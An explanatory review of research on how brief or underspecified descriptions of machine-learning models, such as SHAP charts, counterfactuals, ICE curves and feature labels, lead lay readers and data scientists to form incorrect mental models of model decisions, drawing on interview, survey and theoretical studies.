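# How underspecified model descriptions give developers incorrect mental models of AI decisions

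## What is a developer's mental model, and when is a model description underspecified?

Developers (the people who build, debug, evaluate or deploy machine-learning models) mostly learn how a model makes decisions from descriptions of it. A description might be a chart of the inputs that mattered to a decision, a label on some part of a neural network, or an explanation the model generates for its own decision. Nearly all of these are far shorter than the model they describe, so readers fill in some of what is missing, sometimes incorrectly.

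In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts short descriptions of internal features of GPT-2, an early language model, and asked for phrases that would activate each feature. An internal feature is a pattern inside a neural network that responds to particular inputs. One feature, which responds to clock times followed by "p.m.", was labeled "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One expert took this to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. The label was accurate, but it also fits a feature that responds to evenings in general, and someone who pictures that feature will expect "seven in the evening" to activate it.

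### What a mental model lets a person do

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Carroll and Olson (1987) reviewed research on what software users know in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, and they describe a key property of a mental model as the ability to "run" it. A person can imagine an input and predict the output before using the real system. A developer does this when guessing whether a loan model will reject a self-employed applicant.

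The developer's guess can be right even if their picture of the machinery is wrong. Carroll and Olson describe a kind of model called a surrogate, which matches a system's inputs and outputs perfectly but makes no claim to produce the outputs in the same way. Someone with a surrogate for a pocket calculator would always know the next number on the display but might know nothing about the circuits. A surrogate cannot explain why the system behaves as it does. The psychologist Richard Young found it very difficult to construct an adequate one even for a handheld calculator, which raises the question of whether people ever have them in their heads. A developer can't realistically hope for a complete surrogate of a neural network, but can hope for a mental model that predicts well on the inputs that matter for the job.

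Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of a system's mechanism the term should include. Carroll and Olson reserved it for knowledge of a system's components and how they affect one another. More recent work on AI often uses it more loosely. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) defines an accurate mental model as one that "functionally mirrors" the model's overall behaviour and decision making. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems. It found that the classic division between functional models (how the system behaves) and structural ones (how it works inside) no longer covers all the studies, since some treat people as reasoning about AI by analogy or as if it were a person. The methods vary too. A proposal for a 2027 workshop, *[MM/AI]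 Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), lists interviews, thinking aloud, free drawing, card sorting and prediction tests, and notes that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results difficult to compare.

The functional sense has a large advantage here because anyone can check a mental model by writing down what the person expects, running the AI model, and comparing the two. But a developer who has to repair the AI model, and not only predict its behavior, also needs to understand some of its mechanism.

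Wrong mental models have practical consequences. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. If the belief is false, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Experience does not reliably remove such errors. In a 1981 study that Carroll and Olson review, Mayer and Bayman asked students who were all practised calculator users to predict the results of key-press sequences. Some expected the calculator to evaluate after every number key, some after an operation key such as plus, and some only after the equals key. The study tested students using calculators rather than engineers working with neural networks, so it is at most a warning against assuming that developers are immune to such errors.

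### The descriptions that developers use

Feature attributions are probably the most familiar kind. A feature attribution is a score for how much an input feature (a variable given to the model, such as age or income) contributed to one prediction. SHAP is a common method for computing these scores. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used SHAP in a study of lay people. The model in the study, a small neural network, scored applications for a higher credit-card limit from six input features. One applicant received a score of 31, and the chart for that applicant showed a positive or negative contribution for each feature.

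Two other descriptions of single predictions often appear beside attributions. A counterfactual explanation lists the smallest changes to the input that would produce a different outcome. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots how one person's prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

Labels on internal features are phrases in ordinary language, like the one about "p.m." Another language model usually writes them from text that activates the feature. A formal rule describes the feature in a fixed grammar instead. In the notation of Boggust and colleagues, the "p.m." feature is written `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, which means any expression of time followed by exactly the characters "p.m." Formal rules can also describe whole decisions, for example by listing the conditions under which a model approves a loan.

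A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer, such as "I declined the application because the debts are high relative to income." It reads like a reason from a colleague. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) notes that human explanations often name only some of the causes of an outcome, and that people leave out whatever they assume the listener already knows. Explanations from models trained on human text probably have the same gaps.

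Finally, some descriptions concern where a model fails. Davis and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that warns its driver about poor object detection in fog. Their example of a general description is a note that a bird image classifier relies heavily on the shape and size of the beak. Even if that note is true, a reader could not learn from it which beak leads to which species, or what happens when a branch hides the beak.

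### Underspecification and explanatory scope

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines the solution to a problem as underspecified if many distinct solutions solve the problem equally well. The paper's simplest example is a set of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The reader of a model description also has a problem to solve, which is to work out the model's behaviour from the description. So a description is underspecified when it fits several different behaviours on inputs the reader cares about.

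The final condition matters because every description short of the full model leaves something unspecified. The "p.m." label is good enough for a rough idea of what GPT-2 keeps track of, but too vague for someone who needs to know which sentences will trigger the feature.

Simple arithmetic shows how a correct attribution can be underspecified. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and a third of applicants fall into each income band. Here are two models it might be:

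| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 100 |
| Middle | 40 | 40 |
| High | 100 | 10 |

The average score is 50 under both models. With a single input feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average. Both models give a middle-income applicant a score of 40, so both charts show the same attribution of −10. But moving to high income would raise the applicant's score by 60 points under model A and lower it by 30 under model B. A developer who sees −10 and concludes that more income would help is guessing that the model is A.

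This problem extends beyond toy examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods, including SHAP, that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). It proves that for moderately rich classes of model, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such methods can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses them to infer how the model behaves. They may still do better in particular cases, because how much an attribution reveals depends on the model and the question, but the theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

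The explanatory scope of a description is the set of conclusions that it can validly support. Put in terms of the example, these are the conclusions that hold for every behaviour the description fits. "This applicant's income put the score 10 points below average" is within scope, since it is true of both models. "A higher income would raise the score" is outside it. Xuan and colleagues worked out the scope of their three charts for four questions that an applicant might ask:

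| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on this score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value of this feature raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a given score? | No | Yes | Yes |

No single chart is enough to answer all four questions. The last "yes" for ICE curves seems slightly overstated. Each curve holds the other features fixed, so a reader can safely use it for one change at a time, but adding up the effects of several changes assumes that the features do not interact. This illustrates the difficulty, because the assumption comes from how the method works and a reader cannot see it in the curve.

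### Problems that resemble underspecification

A description can also be wrong, which misleads even a careful reader. Faithfulness is how well a description matches what drives the model's output. Boggust and colleagues tested the faithfulness of feature labels by having a language model write text with the feature turned up and with it switched off. A second language model judged whether the label matched the text written with the feature turned up, compared with the text written with it switched off. An underspecified description may be entirely faithful and still not tell a careful reader enough to predict what the model will do.

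The best evidence that faithfulness is not enough comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023). The study used only logistic regressions and decision trees, which are transparent enough that the explanations were certain to be faithful. Its 200 online participants judged statements about "explicated" information, which the explanation conveys, and "unspecified" information, which it does not. For all four types of explanation, they did worse on the unspecified information, and false explanations cannot account for the difference.

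In practice, it can be hard to tell a false description from an underspecified one. Boggust and colleagues report the rule `[:field musician:]` for a feature that responds to famous musicians by name, such as "Taylor Swift". They say the rule incorrectly implies that the word "guitarist" would strongly activate the feature. Whether one calls the rule false, or just loose enough to fit both names and job titles, depends on how strictly one reads the notation.

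Complexity is a different problem from underspecification. A full list of a neural network's weights determines what the network will do on every input, so it is not underspecified, but nobody can work through it by hand. Models usually called transparent can also be too complex to follow. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), an interview study with 22 industry practitioners, mentions linear models with many variables, trees with many nodes and long lists of rules. The distinction matters because adding detail reduces underspecification but increases complexity. This tradeoff may be less severe than it sounds. In initial results from Narayanan and colleagues, cited in the same paper, more complex explanations made people less efficient and less satisfied, but not necessarily less accurate.

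Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" for a property of training pipelines. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. They found that changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training, can produce models that score alike on the test set but behave differently in deployment. This meaning concerns which model the training process produces, whereas an underspecified description limits what a reader can know about one finished model.

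A test score is itself a description of a model, and it is badly underspecified for a developer who wants to know how the model will behave in a new hospital. Retraining can also change other descriptions, such as explanations. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) cites work by Brunet and colleagues showing that underspecified training can lead to significantly different explanations for models of equal quality. A developer who learned about a model from last month's attribution charts may therefore need new charts after a routine retraining, even if accuracy has not changed.

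### What can be tested

A person who reads a model description may understand it, be able to predict the model's outputs, or know when those outputs will be correct, but success at one of these does not prove success at the others. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) treat comprehension of an explanation, the user's mental model and the user's performance as separate things to measure, and recommend checking how they correlate.

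Understanding a description includes knowing its scope. A developer who can rank the features on a SHAP chart has read it correctly, but has not fully understood it if they think it also shows which way to change each feature. Xuan and colleagues point out that testing whether people can simulate a model does not directly show whether they understood the explanation. Someone might use general knowledge of lending to predict the model's decisions well, despite having misread the chart entirely.

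Simulatability is how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of a description. Davis and colleagues recommend comparing people who get the description with people who do not, on inputs that neither group has seen, because otherwise it is impossible to tell what the description contributed. A description can improve simulatability without being faithful to how the model works. For example, a simple decision tree that copies a neural network's outputs may let a reader predict the network quite well, even though the network contains nothing like a tree. The network's own weights are a faithful description, but it is hard to predict the outputs by reading them.

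Predicting when a model will succeed or fail requires knowing its error boundary, the line between inputs it gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Even perfectly predicting the model's outputs is not enough. A developer may be certain that a model will approve a particular loan but have no idea whether the borrower will repay it, and so not know whether the approval is an error. It is also possible to know something about a model's failures without being able to predict its outputs. For example, a driver may know that a car detects objects badly in fog, but not which object it will miss or what it will report instead.

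## Why does a gap in a description turn into a false belief?

A gap in a description causes harm when readers fill it with a guess and don't realise that part of their answer is guesswork. If they notice that a chart can't answer their question, the gap does little harm, because they can look for another chart or accept that they don't know.

In the interviews for their 2026 credit-card study, Xuan and colleagues heard people do this aloud. They showed lay participants a SHAP chart for an applicant called Alex, who had a score of 31, and asked how the score would change if one feature increased. One participant, P1, noticed that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". The reasoning has four steps:

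1. P1 has a question about what would happen at a higher value.
2. The chart does not answer it. It shows how far Alex's current values moved the score away from the average, and nothing about other values.
3. P1 assumes something about how the chart works, namely that a negative contribution means the value is too low.
4. The minus sign and the assumption together yield an answer.

P1 read the minus sign on the chart correctly but supplied the rule that turned it into advice. Nothing on the chart marks the difference, so such an answer would seem to come straight from the chart.

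Xuan and colleagues call an explanation leaky when a reader can't interpret it correctly without knowing details it hides. The term comes from software engineering, where an abstraction leaks if programmers have to understand the details it was meant to hide. A SHAP chart, for example, works well for a reader who asks which features mattered most to Alex's score, but leaks for one who asks what Alex should change. Every description has a limited scope, but it leaks only when a reader asks a question outside that scope and has no way to tell.

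### What nine lay readers assumed

Xuan and colleagues recruited nine people through flyers on social media. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time. They had two minutes to study each, then answered the applicant's four questions listed earlier using only that chart. The last question used a target score of 50.

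SHAP divides the difference between Alex's score and the model's average output among the features. To find one feature's share, it compares the average output when that feature is fixed at Alex's value with the average output when it is free to vary. It repeats this comparison for every set of other features it could also hold fixed, then takes a weighted average of the differences.

The participants generally answered correctly when the chart held the answer. When it did not, many of them worked one out:

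| Chart | Unsupported conclusion | Assumption behind it | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Whether a higher value would raise the score | A contribution's sign and size show what a change would do | 4 |
| SHAP | What to change | The signs show which way to move each feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | Features in the smallest change are the important ones | 7 |
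| Counterfactual | Whether the current value helped or hurt | A feature that must rise was hurting the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a higher value would raise the score | The effect continues in the same direction | 1 |
| ICE | Which features mattered most | A steeper or more striking curve means more importance | 9 |
| ICE | Whether the current value helped or hurt | The height of the curve at the current value shows this | 6 |
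| ICE | How the model treats other applicants | Alex's curves hold for everyone | 9 |

The first seven rows cover the four interview questions. Participants made 34 of 63 possible errors (seven cases where a chart could not answer a question, times nine people). They made 15 of 18 possible errors with ICE and 7 of 18 with SHAP. Xuan and colleagues write that participants "rarely concluded" that the information was unavailable, which seems a little strong for SHAP, where four of the nine made neither error.

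The wording of the questions may have raised the numbers. "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that an answer exists, and interviewees want to be helpful. The wording is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the 316-person online experiment in the same paper offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer and most participants without extra help still missed the gaps. Nine people are enough to show how the reasoning works, but too few to estimate how common it is. They were also all lay people, so the counts can't be applied to developers.

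### Why a wrong assumption can survive

P1's assumption is wrong as a general rule, but it often gives the right answer. Here is a second pair of models that share a SHAP value, like the two income models earlier. Their only input is a feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often:

| Feature value | Output of model A | SHAP value under A | Output of model B | SHAP value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
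| 0 | 20 | −20 | 70 | +30 |
| 1 | 30 | −10 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 70 | +30 | 20 | −20 |

Both models have an average output of 40, so when the feature is 1, its SHAP value is 30 − 40 = −10 in each. Following P1's rule means raising the feature to 2, which increases the output by 40 in model A but decreases it by 10 in model B.

The −10 does give some information about the other values. If the three outputs average 40, they add up to 120, so the outputs at 0 and 2 must add up to 90, and at least one of them must be above 30. A reader who knows that the feature takes three equally common values can therefore validly conclude that some change to it would raise the output, and P1 was wrong only about the direction.

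The rule gives the right direction whenever the output rises with the feature. That is probably true of many features in a lending model, such as the rate of on-time payments, so someone who relies on the rule will often be right. They may go a long time without meeting a case like model B, and until then they have little reason to doubt their reading of the chart.

The other common assumptions fail in similar ways. Participant P6 reasoned that if a feature needs to increase in the counterfactual, it must have contributed negatively before. Suppose a model outputs 10, 50 and 60 when the feature is 0, 1 and 2, so the average is again 40. An applicant with a value of 1 has to raise it to reach 60, but the current value already contributes +10 relative to that average.

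Participant P2 thought that on-time payment rate had affected Alex's result the most because it had "the steepest curve". Suppose a model adds two parts to get a score. The payment part gives 0, 30 or 60 points, each to a third of applicants, and this applicant gets 30. The part for the number of loans gives 0 points to two thirds of applicants and 15 to the rest, and this applicant gets 15. The payment curve is four times as tall, but compared with the average applicant, this applicant gains nothing from the payment part and 10 points from the loans part. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if a feature's value changed. The feature's contribution to the current score also depends on other applicants' values, which the curve does not show.

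### Why more charts did not correct the belief

Missing information does not seem to be the only cause of false beliefs, since supplying it did not reliably change participants' minds. In the second stage of the interviews, Xuan and colleagues put all three charts side by side on a dashboard. Together the charts could answer all four questions, but most participants picked one they found intuitive and kept using it for everything.

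P1 ranked the features using the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. The match did not prove this, because features with steep curves often do have large contributions. P6 combined two mistakes, judging that the number of loans had helped Alex because it was "at the peak of the curve" and because the counterfactual did not increase it. P7 could not make sense of the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart, so they ignored the one chart they could have used to answer the question about importance.

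The third stage used a conventional chatbot. A language model worked out what the participant wanted to know and chose an explanation method, and ordinary code then computed the result. Participants found what they needed more easily but often kept their old beliefs. P8 read about feature importance but still treated the features in a counterfactual as the important ones. P1 looked up which features mattered across all applicants, found a different ranking from the one for Alex, and called it "very confusing". The chatbot had answered P1's question about all applicants without mentioning that the earlier chart for Alex couldn't answer it.

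A new chart may correct someone's false belief about Alex's score but not their false belief about how to read ICE curves, which could lead them to another wrong answer about the next applicant. Xuan and colleagues compare this to research on learning, which finds that people tend to keep a misconception unless someone points out how it conflicts with the correct account.

Every participant had answered from the single charts before seeing the dashboard, so the interviews show that a dashboard is poor at correcting beliefs people already hold. They did not test what happens when someone starts with all three charts, which is probably the more common situation for a developer.

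### What readers add to an incomplete explanation

The assumptions in the interviews were about how charts work, but readers also make assumptions about the model itself. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) trace these to the way people ordinarily explain what others do. Their paper is a conceptual analysis that draws on psychology and includes no experiment.

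Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the car mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so it drove too fast, and an unseen bump then threw it off the road. According to Jacovi and colleagues, people sort such a story into a few standard parts:

- how the actor represented the world (the car took the limit to be 50)
- what caused that representation (the debris and the sign)
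- causes that bypassed it (the bump)
- a contrast case, meaning the alternative with which the listener compares the event (a drive with a clean camera)

An explanation of an AI system usually leaves some information out, and the reader fills it in. Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution highlights "Mexican". The highlight shows that changing the word would affect the rating, but not which replacements would do so. A reader who compares "Mexican" with "Indian" may conclude that the model responds to nationalities, while one who compares it with "fish" may conclude that it responds to kinds of food. These readers will make different predictions about the next review.

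In another example, a report correctly states that a model detected whiskers in a photo of a cat but omits what caused the detection. The reader naturally assumes that the cat's whiskers caused it. If the model had mistaken blades of grass for whiskers, it would do the same with other grassy photos that contain no whiskers, and the reader would not expect this. Jacovi and colleagues note that this problem is separate from faithfulness, because the explanation never stated that the whiskers in the photo were the cause.

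Both readers generalise from an explanation of one output to a belief about how the model behaves elsewhere, which is what people want explanations for. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if nothing the reader later sees of the model's behaviour contradicts the resulting mental model. By that standard, P1's belief succeeds with model A and fails with model B, even though P1 saw the same chart.

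Jacovi and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that readers of an incomplete explanation "will assume" that behaviour generalises. They softened this in a later version, writing that a reader "may incorrectly assume" the missing parts. The softer wording fits the interviews better, since the number of participants who made a given assumption ranged from one to all nine.

People may fill gaps in a model's description by imagining what they would have done in its place. Studying AI may not prevent this. In a study by Ehsan and colleagues, computer science students on an AI curriculum and people without that background both attributed human-like thinking to an AI system based on its explanations.

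Jacovi and colleagues' first remedy is to supply all the parts, so that the reader has less to assume. The dashboard result is some evidence that this is not enough, although the dashboard added different kinds of chart rather than the contrast cases and causes they have in mind. Their second remedy is interaction, in which readers look for cases that contradict their belief and ask for further explanation when they find one. This seems more promising for errors like P1's, because checking model B's output for the value 2 would expose the mistake.

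### What a chart supports if the reader assumes nothing

One possible remedy is for readers to assume nothing beyond what a description supports. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) work out how much readers could then learn from explanations of single predictions that a separate method computes after training, such as SHAP charts and counterfactuals.

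Their definition starts from the set of models that the reader considers possible. Seeing the model's prediction for one input rules out every model that would have predicted something else. Seeing the explanation as well rules out every remaining model that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step narrows the predictions the model could make on other inputs. More exactly, for a large enough random sample of inputs, there must be a nonzero chance that the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation.

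The SHAP value of −10 passes this test. A reader who knows only that the output at 1 is 30 knows nothing about the outputs at 0 and 2. With the SHAP value, the reader also knows that those two outputs add up to 90, but still not whether to raise or lower the feature. A description can therefore be informative and leave the reader's question unanswered. Günther and colleagues likewise call informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but by no means sufficient.

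Common methods fail even this weak test if the model could be arbitrarily complex:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the output at this input) | any differentiable function | slopes are bounded and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule under which most inputs get the same label as this one) | a decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
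| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth or any continuous function, when the counterfactual is just some input with a different label | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label |

The last row offers less comfort than it seems to. Practical tools search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

The SHAP result is perhaps the most surprising, since SHAP uses the model's outputs on many inputs besides the one it explains. The proof works roughly as follows. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. The SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. If the features vary continuously, any finite number of other applicants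 picked at random will almost certainly share no exact value with the first. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of them in a separate tiny box and give that box any output, while keeping the first applicant's SHAP values the same. The chart therefore rules out no predictions for these other applicants. A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2 to the power K boxes, so with enough applicants it runs out of boxes, and the chart does rule out some predictions.

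More explanations do not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that where one explanation of a given type is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, because a complex enough model can match each explanation by changing its behaviour in a very small region. This doesn't happen in the example with three feature values, because three inputs cover every case and leave none where the model could behave differently.

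These results apply only to what a reader can conclude with certainty, which is a strict standard. They do not show whether many explanations could make some conclusions very probable. They cover only tabular data, so they do not apply directly to language models. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations are useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, which is much of what developers use them for. They see the main problem in high-stakes settings, where people need conclusions they can rely on.

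Even so, the results change what a reader can be blamed for. If the model could be anything, a careful reader of a SHAP chart can conclude nothing about how the model treats other applicants. Anyone who does draw a conclusion must assume something about the model, such as that it is smooth or simple, so what matters is whether the assumption is true. A developer who trained the model as a tree with a maximum depth of three knows about that limit, which makes the chart informative. A lay applicant does not know this, and neither does a developer who receives the chart without any details of the model.

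### How much of the problem lies with the reader?

Other researchers put more weight on the reader's biases. The best-known candidate is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. In their experiments, lay people rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain how these worked. Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, and mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also have little practice giving explanations and no clear idea of what a complete one would look like.

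Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP explanations produce this illusion. They studied 40 people from a university mailing list, each with a moderator, and then 107 online workers who took part alone. Most participants in both studies said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it used seven features to predict whether a borrower would default. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing each feature's SHAP value, and could enter made-up requests to see the model's predictions. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question prediction test and saw their results.

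Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Between exploring the explanations and seeing the test results, their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73 in the moderated study and from 4.75 to 3.64 online. The online workers had averaged 4.33 before they saw any explanations, so they ended up less confident than they began. Participants had some reason to be less confident, since the moderated group got 2.85 of the 8 predictions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing.

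In the moderated group, ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as people had to write their explanation, much as in the original experiments. The online workers' ratings hardly moved until the workers saw their scores. These workers had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with nearly ten in the moderated group. Writing an explanation seems to show people the gaps in their understanding only if they put some effort into it.

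The study gives good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but weaker evidence that SHAP was the cause, because no group took the test without explanations and a low score would probably reduce anyone's confidence. The illusion also does not predict which false belief a person will form. The notes from six participants who thought aloud are more useful for that. Some of them assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, so more dependents should always mean more risk, or always less. When they met a case that broke this pattern, they judged the AI "as illogical" instead of questioning the assumption. P1's rule depends on much the same assumption.

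The earlier 200-person study by Xuan and colleagues, which used fully transparent models, helps to separate the two causes. Each participant saw all four types of explanation, so differences between types cannot come from differences between people. Feature-importance charts and plots of the model's decision surface, which show how the prediction changes as two features vary, were the easiest to read. Participants correctly judged 68% of the statements about what the charts showed and 85% for the plots, compared with 53% for counterfactuals. But they recognised what was missing most often for counterfactuals, though only 39% of the time. General overconfidence alone would not produce this pattern, so the form of the explanation must matter too. The comparison is imperfect because each type needed its own questions, and some may have been harder than others.

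In the same study, "cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. For feature-importance charts, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. Participants who scored higher on questions about what the explanations contained were not significantly better at noticing what was missing.

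In the interview paper, Xuan and colleagues see the two accounts as compatible. Biases influence which assumption a reader makes, and the hidden details determine whether that assumption leads to an error. This seems right, and it suggests that expertise could help in two ways, by giving people better assumptions and by making them more aware of the details. In the 200-person study of lay people, participants with more education were slightly better at recognizing missing information, while knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect. But only seven participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, so we can infer very little from this result about people who build models for a living.

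## Do data scientists misread charts that explain their models?

Many data scientists misread these charts, including some who are confident they understand them. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems that come up in their jobs. They then planted those problems in a dataset and watched 11 practitioners, also at a large technology company, explore it. The 11 included machine-learning (ML) researchers, applied data scientists and interns on ML teams.

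Each participant received a notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) with data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts of a model made of many decision trees. The other six had charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which makes a prediction by adding up one curve for each input feature. A GAM's chart for a feature is a drawing of that curve, so a misreading of it can't be caused by an unfaithful explanation. Both tools also ranked the features across all the data and broke down individual predictions.

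| Problem | How it appeared in the notebook | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of work | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
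| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into four bins | 3 |
| Too little evidence for debugging | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests earned credit.

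The average probably overstates how much the charts helped. The two problems that most participants found hardly required a chart. Anyone might doubt that a model of 1994 incomes works today, and a data scientist should know that 20 examples are too few. Participants succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts at the other four problems. Yet on average they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

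### The spike at age 38

Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, which for age in this dataset was 38. The researchers did this only to high earners, so the model learned that being 38 is a strong sign of a high income. As a rough example, suppose a dataset has 2,500 high earners and 240 people aged 38, of whom 80 are high earners. Changing the age of 250 randomly chosen high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from a third to about two thirds, and hardly changes the share at neighboring ages.

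The age chart therefore had a spike at 38. One participant with GAM charts noticed and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another participant ran some tests on the data, concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7 out of 7. But the test was almost certain to match the chart, because it used the same altered data that the model was trained on.

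Both participants read the chart correctly, but they wrongly assumed that a pattern in the model must reflect something real about people's incomes. A chart of the model can't show whether a pattern comes from the labour market or from data cleaning, so this is another case of readers filling a gap in the information they were given.

The tools' reputation also made people less critical. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". But two others used the tools too little. One of them could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, wanted to recheck every earlier answer, and eventually asked whether SHAP was an interpretability tool at all.

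### What happened when the charts were false

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who rated their own ML experience as at least 3 out of 7. Participants saw the same data and models, but as fixed charts and printed results instead of a notebook. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the rankings and on the breakdowns of individual predictions, so that the features that contributed least appeared most important, and vice versa.

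Participants answered the factual questions about as accurately with the rearranged names as with the correct ones. The questions asked what the charts showed, such as which feature ranked third, so participants could answer them as easily from a false chart as from a true one.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were evidently paying some attention to the content. However, they doubted the model, which had not changed. They were no less confident than the other group in the explanations, which were now false, and no more likely to write down a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool.

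The rearranged names also did not affect ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave low ratings and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds rated it more ready than not. Some had convinced themselves by finding reasons for the model's behavior. One participant with rearranged names wrote that a college education, a private-sector job, a civilian spouse and white race indicate a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another, who saw the correct names, explained widowed people's higher score by saying they are more likely to inherit assets.

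These were hypothetical ratings in an online survey, and a real team would have other checks before a launch. Some participants asked for such checks, including an overall test score. The survey is better evidence that people can come up with an explanation to fit almost any chart than that they would release a bad model.

People using GAM charts answered more questions correctly than people using SHAP charts, felt more confident in their understanding and found the work less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. The two tools differ in their calculations and their graphics, so the study can't show which of these caused the results.

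### Missing from the chart, or ignored in the tutorial?

The survey also asked participants what the axes meant. The score axis was labelled "Score" on the GAM charts and "Shap value" on the SHAP charts.

| Participant's description of the score axis | Breakdown of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Ranking of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
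| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

The figures in the third row may understate what participants understood, since someone who types "SHAP value" into a text box could know more than they wrote. The mistakes in the last row are harder to explain this way, because many of these participants thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data.

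The scores were in log-odds. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of a high income by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% chance to 23%, or a 50% chance to 73%. Someone who takes the score for a prediction will misjudge how much a feature matters, and nothing on the axis would show them the mistake. Some charts also had different axis ranges. One of the 11 notebook users called this a "cardinal sin", but many of the others did not notice and misjudged how much each feature had contributed.

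The chart was underspecified on its own, but participants also had a tutorial that covered the basic mathematics and the meaning of the charts. Kaur and colleagues could not tell how much of the tutorial people had absorbed. The failure at age 38 was different because neither the chart nor the tutorial contained the answer, and participants had to look at the data. A better axis title might help someone who mistakes a score for a prediction, but it would not help someone who believes that 38-year-olds really earn more.

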